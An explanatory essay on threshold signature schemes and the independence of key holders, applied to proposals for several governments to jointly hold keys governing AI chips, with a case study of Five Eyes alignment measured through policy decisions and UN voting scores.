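# Correlated loyalties among key holders: threshold schemes, shared suppliers and AI chip keys

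## What a threshold scheme promises, and what it takes for granted about the holders

A threshold scheme divides control of a cryptographic key among n holders, so that any k of them can use the key together but no smaller group can. The holders can be people, companies or states. The key is often a signing key, a secret number used to sign messages such as software updates or commands to a machine. Anyone can check a signature against the matching public key, and a device that trusts that public key will act on any message with a valid signature. Splitting the signing key avoids having a single owner who could be targeted by theft, bribery or a court order.

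The safety gained by splitting a key depends on who holds the shares. Five of seven signatures are easier to obtain than they seem if five of the signers answer to the same ally or keep their shares in devices from the same factory. This problem affects proposals for several governments to jointly hold keys that would govern AI chips, and cryptography alone cannot solve it.

### Splitting a secret

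The basic technique is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley devised independently in 1979. Shamir's version uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7, and the person who knows it, whom cryptographers call the dealer, wants any two of three holders to be able to recover it. All arithmetic runs modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line p(x) = 7 + 3x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, and each holder receives the height at another point:

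- Holder 1 gets p(1) = 10.
- Holder 2 gets p(2) = 13, which leaves 2.
- Holder 3 gets p(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

If holders 1 and 2 pool their shares, they see the line go from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 10 means subtracting 3, which gives 7. Either of the other pairs can also recover 7.

Holder 2 alone knows only that the line passes through height 2 at x = 2. A secret of 0 with slope 1 would fit, and so would a secret of 4 with slope 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the share leaves all eleven equally likely, however much computing power the holder has. Real schemes replace 11 with a very large prime number, and for a higher k they replace the line with a curve that takes k points to determine. Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019),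 in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, work through a 3-of-5 case with the curve 6 + 9x + 8x², also modulo 11.

### Signing without putting the key back together

Secret sharing protects a key in storage, but ordinary signing software needs the whole key. The holders therefore have to reassemble it to sign, and whoever runs the machine they use then has the key. Threshold signing avoids this because each holder computes with their share separately, and only the results are combined.

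The simplest illustration uses RSA, a common signature method, which Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev describe in general terms in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (2019). In an example with small numbers, the public modulus is 33, the public exponent is 3 and the secret exponent is 7. To sign the message 2, the owner raises it to the secret exponent, which gives 2⁷ = 128, or 29 modulo 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising 29 to the public exponent, which gives 2 modulo 33.

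Now the dealer splits the secret exponent 7 into 5, 9 and 13, which add up to 27, or 7 modulo 20. Exponents here work modulo 20, a number that can only be worked out from the prime factors of 33. With real key sizes, only the dealer knows the factors. Working modulo 33, the first holder computes 2⁵ and gets 32, the second gets 17 from 2⁹, and the third gets 8 from 2¹³. Multiplying 32 × 17 × 8 gives 29 modulo 33, the same signature as before, and no holder has seen the number 7.

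This toy version needs all three holders. Versions that need any k of n holders combine the parts in a more complicated way. In all such schemes the result is indistinguishable from a signature by a single owner, so devices can check it in the usual way, but it does not reveal which holders took part. Where that matters, designers can use a multi-signature, in which each holder has a separate key and the signatories are identifiable.

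The number of holders, n, leaves out two participants: the dealer, who knows the whole key at the start, and the machine that relays requests to the holders and combines their answers. Holders can do without a dealer by generating the key jointly, so that it never exists in one place, although this is harder for RSA than for some other methods. Seven holders who rely on one dealer and one relay are therefore not seven separate points of control.

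### Capture and blocking

A threshold scheme can fail in two ways. In capture, one actor gains the use of k holders' shares and can sign anything. In blocking, at least n − k + 1 of the n holders refuse or are unable to sign, which leaves fewer than the k needed.

With seven holders and k = 5, capture takes five holders and blocking takes three. If k is 6, capture takes six, but two holders can block. At k = 7, a single holder can block, and losing one share makes the key permanently unusable. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a given n, each additional holder needed for capture reduces the number needed to block by one. Making both harder requires more holders. A 6-of-9 scheme, for example, takes six to capture and four to block.

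A holder can block a signature by sending a wrong number as well as by staying silent. In the RSA example, one wrong number spoils the whole product. Checking the signature against the public key reveals the fault at once, so the holder can't forge a signature this way, but the group still doesn't have a valid one. More elaborate schemes let the other holders identify the bad contribution and carry on without it.

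### Where independence comes in

The security proof for a k-of-n signature scheme shows, roughly, that an adversary who controls fewer than k holders can neither learn the key nor forge a signature, provided that the underlying mathematics is as hard as cryptographers believe and the setup and communications are as described. Some designs have a stricter limit, such as fewer than a third of the holders. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) states the general condition that the scheme stays secure as long as the number of corrupted parties does not exceed the threshold.

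That condition does not require the holders to be independent. The proofs assume a single adversary who directs all the corrupt holders at once and, in the stronger versions, picks them one after another while watching the protocol run. The guarantee therefore holds even if k − 1 holders collude perfectly. It fails once the adversary controls k, whether five holders were compromised through five unrelated burglaries or through one telephone call.

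The assumption that holders are independent comes in later, when somebody argues that k corruptions are improbable. Suppose, for illustration, that there are seven holders with k = 5, and that each has a 5% chance of falling to the adversary over some period. If these chances are independent, the probability that exactly five holders fall is 21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95², or 5.9 in a million, where 21 is the number of ways to choose five holders out of seven. The chance that six or seven fall adds another 0.1 in a million. The adversary therefore has about a 6 in a million chance of capturing the key, compared with 50,000 in a million for a key with one owner.

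That is an improvement by a factor of about 8,000. All of it comes from multiplying 0.05 by itself, which is valid only if the holders are compromised independently of one another. If the only danger were a flaw or an order that reached all seven holders together, the probability of capture would be 5% again, the same as for an unsplit key.

The same arithmetic quantifies the tradeoff between capture and blocking. In the table, each holder has a 5% chance of coming under the adversary's control and a separate 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign, with all of these events again assumed to be independent.

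| k (of 7) | Capture, per million | Holders needed to block | Blocking, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44,400 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3,760 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 194 | 4 | 194 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 3,760 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 2 | 44,400 |

A 2-of-7 scheme is barely safer against capture than a single owner. Brandão and colleagues point out more generally that more shares give an attacker more places to try, and that splitting a key with a low threshold can make it less secure than leaving it whole, even when the attacker must attack each holder separately.

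They also warn that the risk grows over time. Suppose the 5% is an annual figure and a compromised holder stays compromised. After ten years, each holder has a 40% chance of being compromised, and the probability that at least five of the seven are compromised is nearly 10%, even if the holders are fully independent. The standard remedy is resharing, in which the holders replace all their shares with fresh ones for the same key, so that stolen old shares become worthless. This works against a thief who copied a share and left, but not against an intruder who is still inside the holder's systems or a holder who is loyal to someone else, since both receive the new share.

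### What NIST asks about the holders

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the US federal government, has been working towards guidance on threshold schemes since 2018. In its 2019 report, NISTIR 8214, Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev write that a threshold value does not by itself show how difficult it is to compromise that many components. Their example is an operating system bug that all the components share. An attacker who has found the bug and broken into one component can break into the rest with almost no extra effort, so the threshold scheme is as easy to defeat as an undivided key with the same bug.

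Their answer is diversity at several levels, including operating system, vendor, processor architecture, physical location and access control, because components that differ in one respect may be identical in another. Even for a group of hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that store a key and sign with it) with different operating systems and vendors, they say the probability analysis applies only if a steady rate of compromise is plausible for the attack in question. They add that the effort an attack needs may be unpredictable until the attack happens, a difficulty that using different vendors does not remove. They also ask anyone proposing a standard what dependency exists between compromises of different components, which is the right question, but they leave it open.

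The January 2026 call, NIST IR 8214C, invites teams to submit threshold schemes for public analysis. In it, Brandão and Peralta set out 48 mandatory requirements. Judging by the list of their subjects, none is about who the holders are or how independent they are of one another. The security requirements concern the adversary. Teams must prove their scheme secure against corrupt holders who break the protocol. They must also discuss an adversary who chooses targets as the attack proceeds, and how the scheme could recover from one who keeps corrupting more holders over time. The call also recommends describing what breaks if the assumption about the threshold fails. It represents the holders as n agreed identifiers, such as n public keys, and how everyone came to agree on them may be outside the call's scope.

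NIST's call comes closest to addressing this issue when it asks teams to name uses for which their thresholds are adequate and welcomes comments on the security of deployment. By autumn 2026, NIST had collected 60 preview write-ups over three rounds, but the full submissions had not yet arrived.

This omission is understandable, because a cryptographer who submits an algorithm cannot know whether seven rival states or seven servers in one basement will run it. But a scheme can therefore meet every one of these requirements without anyone checking that its holders are independent. Identifiers don't establish that independence. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev mention the Sybil attack, in which one actor breaks any threshold by posing as many participants. Certificates can keep strangers out of the group, but they cannot show that two certified members are controlled by different parties.

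At least three things can cause several holders to fail together. Holders may share a loyalty, so one government or alliance leader can ask several of them for the same signature and expect to get it. They may share equipment, so one flaw or backdoor compromises several holders' devices. Or they may share an operator or a source of information, so one party runs the machines for several holders or decides what they see when they are asked to sign.

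NIST's advice on diversity covers equipment well, and the 2019 bulletin also mentions distributing components across different operators, but neither mentions loyalty. Shared information raises a different problem. The call allows for a malicious intermediary that passes signing requests to the holders, but a holder who signs a false request in good faith need not count as corrupt under the proof's definition. The adversary can then obtain the signature it wants without controlling any holders, even though the proof's condition is met.

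## Proposals for jointly held AI chip keys

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed plan for giving several governments joint control of AI chips, called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, an auxiliary chip that handles all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip. The guarantee processor's low-level software, or firmware, could contain rules, such as one that stops the AI chip from contributing to any training run above a certain size.

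Whoever can sign new firmware for the chips can change what they do. On many devices today, only the manufacturer can do this. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that a device with a feature called Secure Boot runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. A guarantee processor could instead store the public keys of several parties and accept an update only when enough of them have signed it.

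Keys could also control operating licences. A licence is a signed permission with an expiry date, and a chip without a current one refuses certain kinds of work, or all work. Because a chip's owner can block a "stop" message from reaching it, Petrie and colleagues regard an expiring permission as the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. The holders of a licensing key can also refuse a single company or training run, whereas a set of rules would generally apply to every chip.

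Petrie and Aarne include a short program for checking an update. It computes a fingerprint of the firmware file, then checks each signature against the signer's public key, skipping any signer who isn't on its list or has already been counted. It accepts the update once it has found k valid signatures. Because this is a multi-signature, it leaves a record of who approved what. The program still counts two signers separately if both take orders from the same government.

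### A veto for every approver

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic scheme in which every member of a small set of approvers must sign each update. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, and the factory would put their public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Each update would expire after a set period, such as three months, and the device would then lock unless its owner had installed a newer one. Without this expiry, owners could escape stricter rules by never updating.

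Requiring every approver to sign strongly protects against capture. Six of seven approvers could belong to one alliance and still be unable to impose a rule on the seventh. But any approver can block a new rule, so the approver most willing to take risks effectively sets the level of caution for everyone. Adding approvers makes this worse and slows decisions, which is a problem when the technology is moving quickly. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as a single approver, to give them a stake in the agreement. A group of states that votes together would then also count only once.

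Blocking becomes much more serious once updates expire. If the approvers can't agree on the next update, every device locks when the current one runs out. The basic version therefore lets some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current update without changing it. With three approvers, the size of that fraction determines what they can do to one another:

- **One signature extends.** All three must refuse before the devices lock. But an approver can agree to a stricter update, secretly extend the old one and go on using it in some of its data centres.
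- **Two signatures extend.** Any two approvers can lock the devices by refusing, and any two can secretly extend the old rules.
- **Three signatures extend.** A secret extension takes all three, but any one of them can lock the devices.

Aarne and Petrie point out that under majority extension, two of three approvers can threaten to withhold approval unless the third meets their demands. Carrying out the threat would normally lock the two approvers' own chips as well. They would lose much less if they had found a way around the mechanism on their own chips, a danger that Aarne and Petrie raise for a single approver. Aarne and Petrie also note that some people might welcome the power to block the system, since it could force other states to share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules.

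They suggest two remedies for secret extensions. Chips could report which firmware they are running, although a state could claim that some of its chips had gone missing and so couldn't report. Or each approver could keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and does not sign conflicting versions. The details still need research, and if every approver used the same design, a flaw in it could expose all their keys.

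### Voting by k of n

The main alternative in Aarne and Petrie's appendix is to require k of n votes for an update. Some states could have more votes than others, and even a large multinational company might negotiate a vote. A single state then can't block every change, which makes the system faster but lets the majority impose changes on the outvoted states. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a coalition slowing down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country, perhaps over a political dispute or to make a leading AI developer share its technology.

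A major state needs at least n − k + 1 votes to protect itself, one more than the paper's figure of n − k. Under a 5-of-7 rule, if a state has only two votes, the other holders have the five needed to pass the update.

A country's votes could go to several independent representatives, each free to vote differently. But Aarne and Petrie say in a footnote that states would probably have an incentive to force their representatives to vote as a bloc. Suppose one state appoints three of the seven representatives, another appoints two, and an update needs five votes to pass. If each state's representatives vote as a bloc, the two governments can pass any update they agree on, and the first can block every update by itself.

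Because of the risk of collusion, Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, so they concentrate on the version with approvers. They add that states might accept a supermajority if they were sufficiently unsure which of them would be outvoted. The choice therefore depends partly on how predictable the coalitions are, because a state that expects the same partners to oppose it every time has little reason to give up its veto.

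Collusion also matters when states build the device. For two blocs that distrust each other, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one designed and manufactured by each bloc. Everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor is then useless unless the other has a matching one. Countries outside both blocs can trust the device only if they trust the blocs not to collude. Adding inspectors from a third country wouldn't remove that condition if that country belonged to one of the blocs. The mechanism that compares the outputs also needs an enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps several nested enclosures from different blocs.

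### When refusal is the danger

Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting abuse by letting a chip run with an operating licence from any one of a set of major states. No government could then shut down a user alone, because the user could get a licence from another. Disabling a chip would take a refusal by every state in the set, so the danger is that they all refuse together. In most discussions of threshold keys, the fear is instead that too many holders will sign.

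Suppose that three states issue licences. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly granting a particular licence when it ought to refuse, and a 5% chance of wrongly refusing one when it ought to grant it. If the states decide independently, the chances of a wrong result are as follows:

| Signatures needed for a licence (of 3) | Wrongful licence | Wrongful shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| 2 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
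| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

If the three states always act together, every figure in the table becomes 5%. When any one licence is enough, a wrongful shutdown becomes 400 times as likely and a wrongful licence about a third as likely. When all three must sign, the effects are reversed. If two of the states always act together and the third is independent, the chance of a wrongful shutdown under the one-licence rule is 0.25%, which is 20 times the figure for three independent states.

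The right key holders for one rule may therefore be wrong for another. A group of close allies, however large, is a poor safeguard for a country that they are all likely to sanction at the same time. Evidence on how often allied governments act together is thus as relevant to refusals as to approvals.

Aarne and Petrie include a mutual veto among the ways to preserve a balance of power. Each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing capacity through a licence mechanism. They don't expect the blocs to use the veto regularly. It is meant to give states that had fallen behind enough leverage to negotiate a slowdown or access to the leaders' technology. If two blocs secretly coordinated, they would gain little extra power to shut down a third, since each could already do so alone, but the third could no longer count on them to restrain each other.

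A fallback set of rules would make refusal less damaging in any of these arrangements. For example, a chip whose licence or update had expired could still work in a small cluster or run models that authorities had permanently approved as safe. But the holders couldn't force owners to install corrections to the fallback rules, so a loophole in them might stay open. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that major states would accept a fallback that shut them out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

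### Keys fixed in the circuit

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a licence mechanism that would be much harder to remove from a chip. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or routing data, and performs it only while the block has usage allowance left.

The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. To increase it, a block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. An old licence can't be reused because each request has a different number. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits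 around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

The public keys for checking licences would be part of the circuit itself, so no one could change them after manufacture. An attacker would gain nothing by reading them, since they are public. The private key would be the weak point, because a thief who obtained it could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends guarding against theft with a quorum in which "multiple independent parties" must cooperate, but says that how they decide on authorisation is outside the paper's scope.

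Suppose that three years after the chips go on sale, five of the seven holders in a 5-of-7 scheme turn out to answer to the same government. Nobody can change the keys in the circuit. If the circuit contains a single public key and the holders have shares of the matching private key, resharing can give new shares to a different group, but the five can keep their old shares and go on signing with them. If the circuit instead contains seven public keys and counts signatures, a replacement holder would have to take over an existing private key, and the previous holder could keep a copy.

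Petrie recommends different authorisation keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key doesn't affect every batch. This would also allow later batches to have different holders, but chips already in use would remain under the old holders. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, that a generation of chips remains useful for the most advanced AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches. A mistake in choosing the holders could therefore matter for several years, even if the next generation corrected it.

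FlexHEG firmware is more adaptable, since Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change both the list of signers and the number of signatures needed. But the existing holders must sign that update. Under a 5-of-7 rule, three allied holders can block their own removal. Five allied holders can remove the other two, or lower the threshold so that they need fewer partners. If all seven must sign, any holder can block their own removal. Changing the list therefore works best when the problem comes to light before the allied group is large enough to block the change. Keys fixed in the circuit prevent a majority from expelling a minority, but they provide no way to replace a majority that was never independent. Aarne and Petrie would like rules that limit what future rules can do, but they consider these technically difficult to write.

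### How far chip controls had got by December 2026

The idea of jointly signing chip rules predates these designs. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, described firmware that several parties would renew periodically, with multi-signature contracts as one possible method. But in April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility survey, still called enforcement built into hardware "largely theoretical".

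The Chip Security Act, the measure closest to becoming US law, would locate chips without giving anyone a key to them. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. In early December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill had not yet passed. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would not allow anyone to disable a diverted chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

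Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, wants to go further. His original 2025 plan would also have stopped chips from starting up without the proper export licence, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In November 2026 he announced a new bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its operating licence before going online. That would be close to the licence mechanism in the flexHEG papers, but the published accounts of Foster's plans mention no role for other governments in issuing the licences.

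Commercial products are at about the same stage as the Act. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. The tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This deployment of location checks is substantial, but it doesn't split authority over the chips among independent holders.

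Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop their own systems but would not put keys on chips, and it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Even with political support, putting jointly held keys on chips would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace other chips in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. For a manufacturer starting in December 2026, that means between mid-2030 and late 2034. Firmware changes to existing chips could come sooner but would offer weaker protection against physical attack.

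### The missing test of independence

The choice of key holders has received much less attention than the hardware. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes among its open questions which authorities or parties are best placed to control an off-switch. Petrie's protection against key theft relies on independent parties, but the paper gives no criteria for recognising them. Aarne and Petrie repeatedly discuss collusion, and their rules for approvers are partly meant to limit the harm it can do. But the rules include no test of whether two approvers are independent and no procedure for responding if an alliance forms later.

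They are much more specific about the factories. They propose that one party make the guarantee processors and another test them, that each production line's output go to randomly chosen testing facilities, and that staff undergo background checks for connections to intelligence agencies. They suggest no comparable checks on the approvers, whose signatures would set the rules for every chip the factories produce.

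## Five Eyes: how far do allied governments act as one?

The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s. Officials call the group Five Eyes, after a marking that restricted secret papers to "AUS/CAN/NZ/UK/US Eyes Only". Each country has its own legislature, courts and armed forces, so on paper they would be five separate key holders. But few governments have worked together so closely in secret for so long, so their record is a good test of how many separate holders they would be in practice.

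### What the five share

American and British codebreaking authorities signed the basic agreement, UKUSA, in 1946. Its text stayed secret until June 2010, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, released papers from 1940 to 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). The governments have published much less about later terms. The most detailed text is in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a revision that representatives of the two agencies had informally agreed to by October 1956.

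Under those terms, each side continuously gave the other all its raw intercepts, finished reports and technical material, without being asked. They also shared codebreaking methods. Either side could withhold information about a method if its special interests required it, but it had to describe what it was withholding well enough to convey its significance.

Canada, Australia and New Zealand were not parties to the agreement, but took part on condition that they followed the same security rules. NSA's governing board could make arrangements with the Australian or New Zealand authorities only through London or with London's approval, while for Canada it only had to hear London's views first. The signals centre in Melbourne was a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organisation with a mixed staff, and GCHQ controlled its technical work. A list of member states would not have shown that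 control. In signals intelligence, the five governments of the mid-1950s were closer to two controllers than to five. Australia has long had its own national agency, so the old terms are a poor guide to who directs whom today.

Sharing on this scale makes the partners depend on one another for collection. NSA and GCHQ agreed to exchange proposals for eliminating duplicated work. A government that relies on its partner to cover a region saves money, but it loses that coverage if the partner stops sharing. A supplier can stop quickly. In March 2025 the United States briefly suspended intelligence support to Ukraine, which is outside Five Eyes, according to the Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026).

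The partners also shared equipment. Under the 1950s terms, they were to use common cryptographic aids on joint communications, keep exclusive lines between their agencies and help each other with equipment of all types. Liaison officers normally had unrestricted access to the parts of the host agency that produced intelligence.

In all five countries, the signals agency also helps protect the government's own communications, so a government that received a share of a chip key would probably ask that agency how to store it. Five agencies that trust one another's advice could easily recommend the same hardware security module. One flaw in that module would then expose all five shares without any government asking another for anything. The flaw could be deliberate, since allied intelligence services once secretly owned a company that sold cipher machines to other governments.

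### Decisions the five reached together

All five governments eventually restricted Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, but they took nearly four years to do it:

- **August 2018.** A new US law bars federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment. Ten days later, Australia excludes the company from its 5G mobile networks.
- **November 2018.** New Zealand's signals agency rejects a telephone company's plan to build its 5G network with Huawei equipment.
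- **January 2020.** The UK allows Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its networks, despite American warnings that this could affect intelligence sharing.
- **July 2020.** The UK reverses this decision and orders operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027.
- **May 2022.** Canada announces its own ban.

Canada excluded Huawei 45 months after Australia did. The UK at first turned down a direct American request to do so. It later changed course, explaining that new US export rules had cut Huawei off from American chip technology, so British officials could no longer vouch for its products. Sweden, which is outside the alliance, also excluded Huawei in 2020, so some of the agreement probably came from a shared view of the risk.

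A coalition that takes 45 months to form would be little help to someone who needs five signatures this month, but it could form while a chip with licensing keys fixed in its circuits is still in use.

The five moved faster on encryption. In August 2018 their ministers jointly called on technology companies to give authorities lawful access to encrypted data, and warned that they might otherwise legislate. They repeated the call in October 2020 with India and Japan. In February 2025 newspapers reported that the UK had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups worldwide. American officials objected, and in August the US director of national intelligence said that the UK had agreed to drop the demand. Both governments had endorsed lawful access in principle, but that committed them to very little, and they disagreed over an order to an American company that covered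 Americans' data.

The five governments also make joint statements about AI. Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, reported a rare joint call in June for organisations to act against threats from advanced AI. The five countries' security ministers then included a section on AI and national security in their communiqué of 28 August (Home Office, *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026*, 2026). The five already work together on AI, so if one asked the others to sign an emergency restriction on AI chips, they would be more likely to agree than their general foreign policies suggest. However, warning companies about a danger is much easier than disabling their computers.

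### Decisions that split them

In February 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by an American destroyer because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cut back military and intelligence cooperation, and in 1986 it suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the two countries' defence treaty with Australia. New Zealand kept its policy and made it law in 1987. It also remained part of the Five Eyes signals intelligence network, and the two countries' agencies continued to cooperate in secret despite the public dispute.

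In 2003 the UK and Australia joined the American invasion of Iraq, while Canada and New Zealand stayed out. On 21 September 2025 the UK, Canada and Australia all recognised the State of Palestine against American wishes, acting much more closely together than they had over Huawei. New Zealand announced a few days later that it would not recognise it yet. Brangwin, in *UN voting patterns reflect the changing geopolitical landscape*, records that Australia had already begun voting for resolutions on the occupied Palestinian territory that it used to oppose or abstain on.

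The United States has also differed from the other four on Ukraine. In February 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a European-backed UN General Assembly resolution on the war (Fortune, 2025), while the other four voted for it.

Disagreement then affected intelligence sharing. WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence* (2025) cites a November 2025 CNN report that the UK had suspended sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered the American strikes on them unlawful. The strikes had killed 83 people by then. The Atlantic Council's commentary also mentions reports that Canada may have stopped or adjusted its sharing on the boats. In March 2026 President Trump criticised NATO members and Australia for declining to support the American and Israeli attacks on Iran or to help secure the Strait of Hormuz.

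These limits appear narrow. The Atlantic Council describes them as an erosion of trust that has not yet become a "sea change", and says intelligence cooperation often continues quietly during political disputes. Still, in June 2026 members of the US Congress were trying to protect cooperation with the Five Eyes and Japan while many allies questioned Washington's reliability, according to Intelligence Online's *US Congress pushes for more Indo-Pacific intelligence sharing* (2026). By September allies were moving towards greater autonomy in intelligence, according to a second Atlantic Council commentary, *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026).

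Four of these decisions fit a simple table:

| Decision | US | UK | Canada | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Restricted Huawei by the end of 2018 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voted for the European-backed Ukraine resolution, February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognised Palestine, September 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

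Suppose the Five Eyes countries each held one key in a 5-of-7 scheme. Capturing the scheme through the alliance would take all five, and no row of the table shows all five saying yes. Blocking a signature would take only three, and every row has at least three on the same side. If the threshold were three keys (k = 3), the three members that invaded Iraq could have signed without anyone else.

The table can't show how often the five disagree, because it leaves out nearly all the routine matters on which they cooperate. The United States and Canada differ in every row, but nobody would conclude that they are independent. New Zealand matches the United States twice and the UK matches it only once, but if the Huawei row covered events only up to mid-2022, the two would be tied. The result depends largely on which questions are chosen, a problem political scientists try to reduce by using many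 more votes and choosing them by a fixed rule.

### Four ways to measure alignment

The simplest measure is the share of UN General Assembly votes on which two countries agree. The US State Department calculates each member's agreement with the United States every year, and Jewish Virtual Library republishes the figures. Of the 95 contested votes in 2024, the UK voted with the United States on 64 and against it on 13, which leaves 18. Counting each of those 18 as half a match gives 73 out of 95, or 77%, which is the published figure.

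A similarity score called S, which Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter proposed in 1999, treats partial agreement more generously. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations Voting* (2026) gives a version for UN votes in which yes counts as 1, abstention as 0 and no as −1:

S = 1 − (sum of squared differences) / 4N

N is the number of votes that both countries cast. In the average, full agreement on a vote counts as 1, yes against no as 0, and an abstention against either as 0.75. If one side abstained in each of the UK's 18 remaining cases, the squared differences add up to 13 × 4 + 18 × 1 = 70, and S is 1 − 70/380, or 0.82. Canada, with 58 matches and 12 opposite votes, scores 74% on the State Department's measure and 0.81 on S. Its gap with the UK almost disappears on S because Canada had more partial agreements.

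Both measures give equal weight to a resolution that splits the world into rival camps and one that nearly everyone supports. In 2017 Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten published a method that estimates how informative each vote is. It assigns every country a position on a line, called its ideal point, which can change over time. Each resolution has a number β for how strongly a country's position affects its vote, and two thresholds that separate no from abstention and abstention from yes. The vote of a country at position θ depends on where βθ plus a random error falls relative to the two thresholds.

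For example, suppose β = 1, the thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5, and the error has a standard normal distribution. A country at θ = 1 then has a 69% chance of voting yes, a 24% chance of abstaining and a 7% chance of voting no. For a country at θ = 0, the chances are 31%, 38% and 31%. If β were 0, both countries would have the same chances, and the vote would give no information about their positions. The method estimates the positions, the βs and the thresholds together from all the votes. It uses resolutions that return year after year as fixed reference points, so a change in the agenda is less likely to look like a change in a country's views.

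The distance between two ideal points then measures how differently the countries vote. It runs from 0 to about 5.4, according to *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025). Airaudo, de Soyres and colleagues (2025), in *Fragmentation?*, report scores on a more convenient scale, with the United States at 1 and China at −1. A country near 0 is roughly as far from one as from the other. The table combines scores from the Federal Reserve's data for that note with the State Department's agreement rates:

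| Country | Score, 2021 | Score, 2023 | Score, economic votes only, 2021 | Agreement with US, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 77% |
| Canada | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 74% |
| Australia | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 72% |
| New Zealand | −0.36 | 0.05 | −0.47 | 62% |
| France (non-member) | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 72% |
| Hungary (non-member) | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 77% |
| Israel (non-member) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 89% |

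The scores in this table do not separate Five Eyes members from other countries. In 2023 France and Hungary scored higher than Canada and Australia. New Zealand was about halfway between the United States and China, almost level with Japan at 0.03 and far from India at −0.69. Yet New Zealand has had decades of access to American signals intelligence that France and Hungary have not had.

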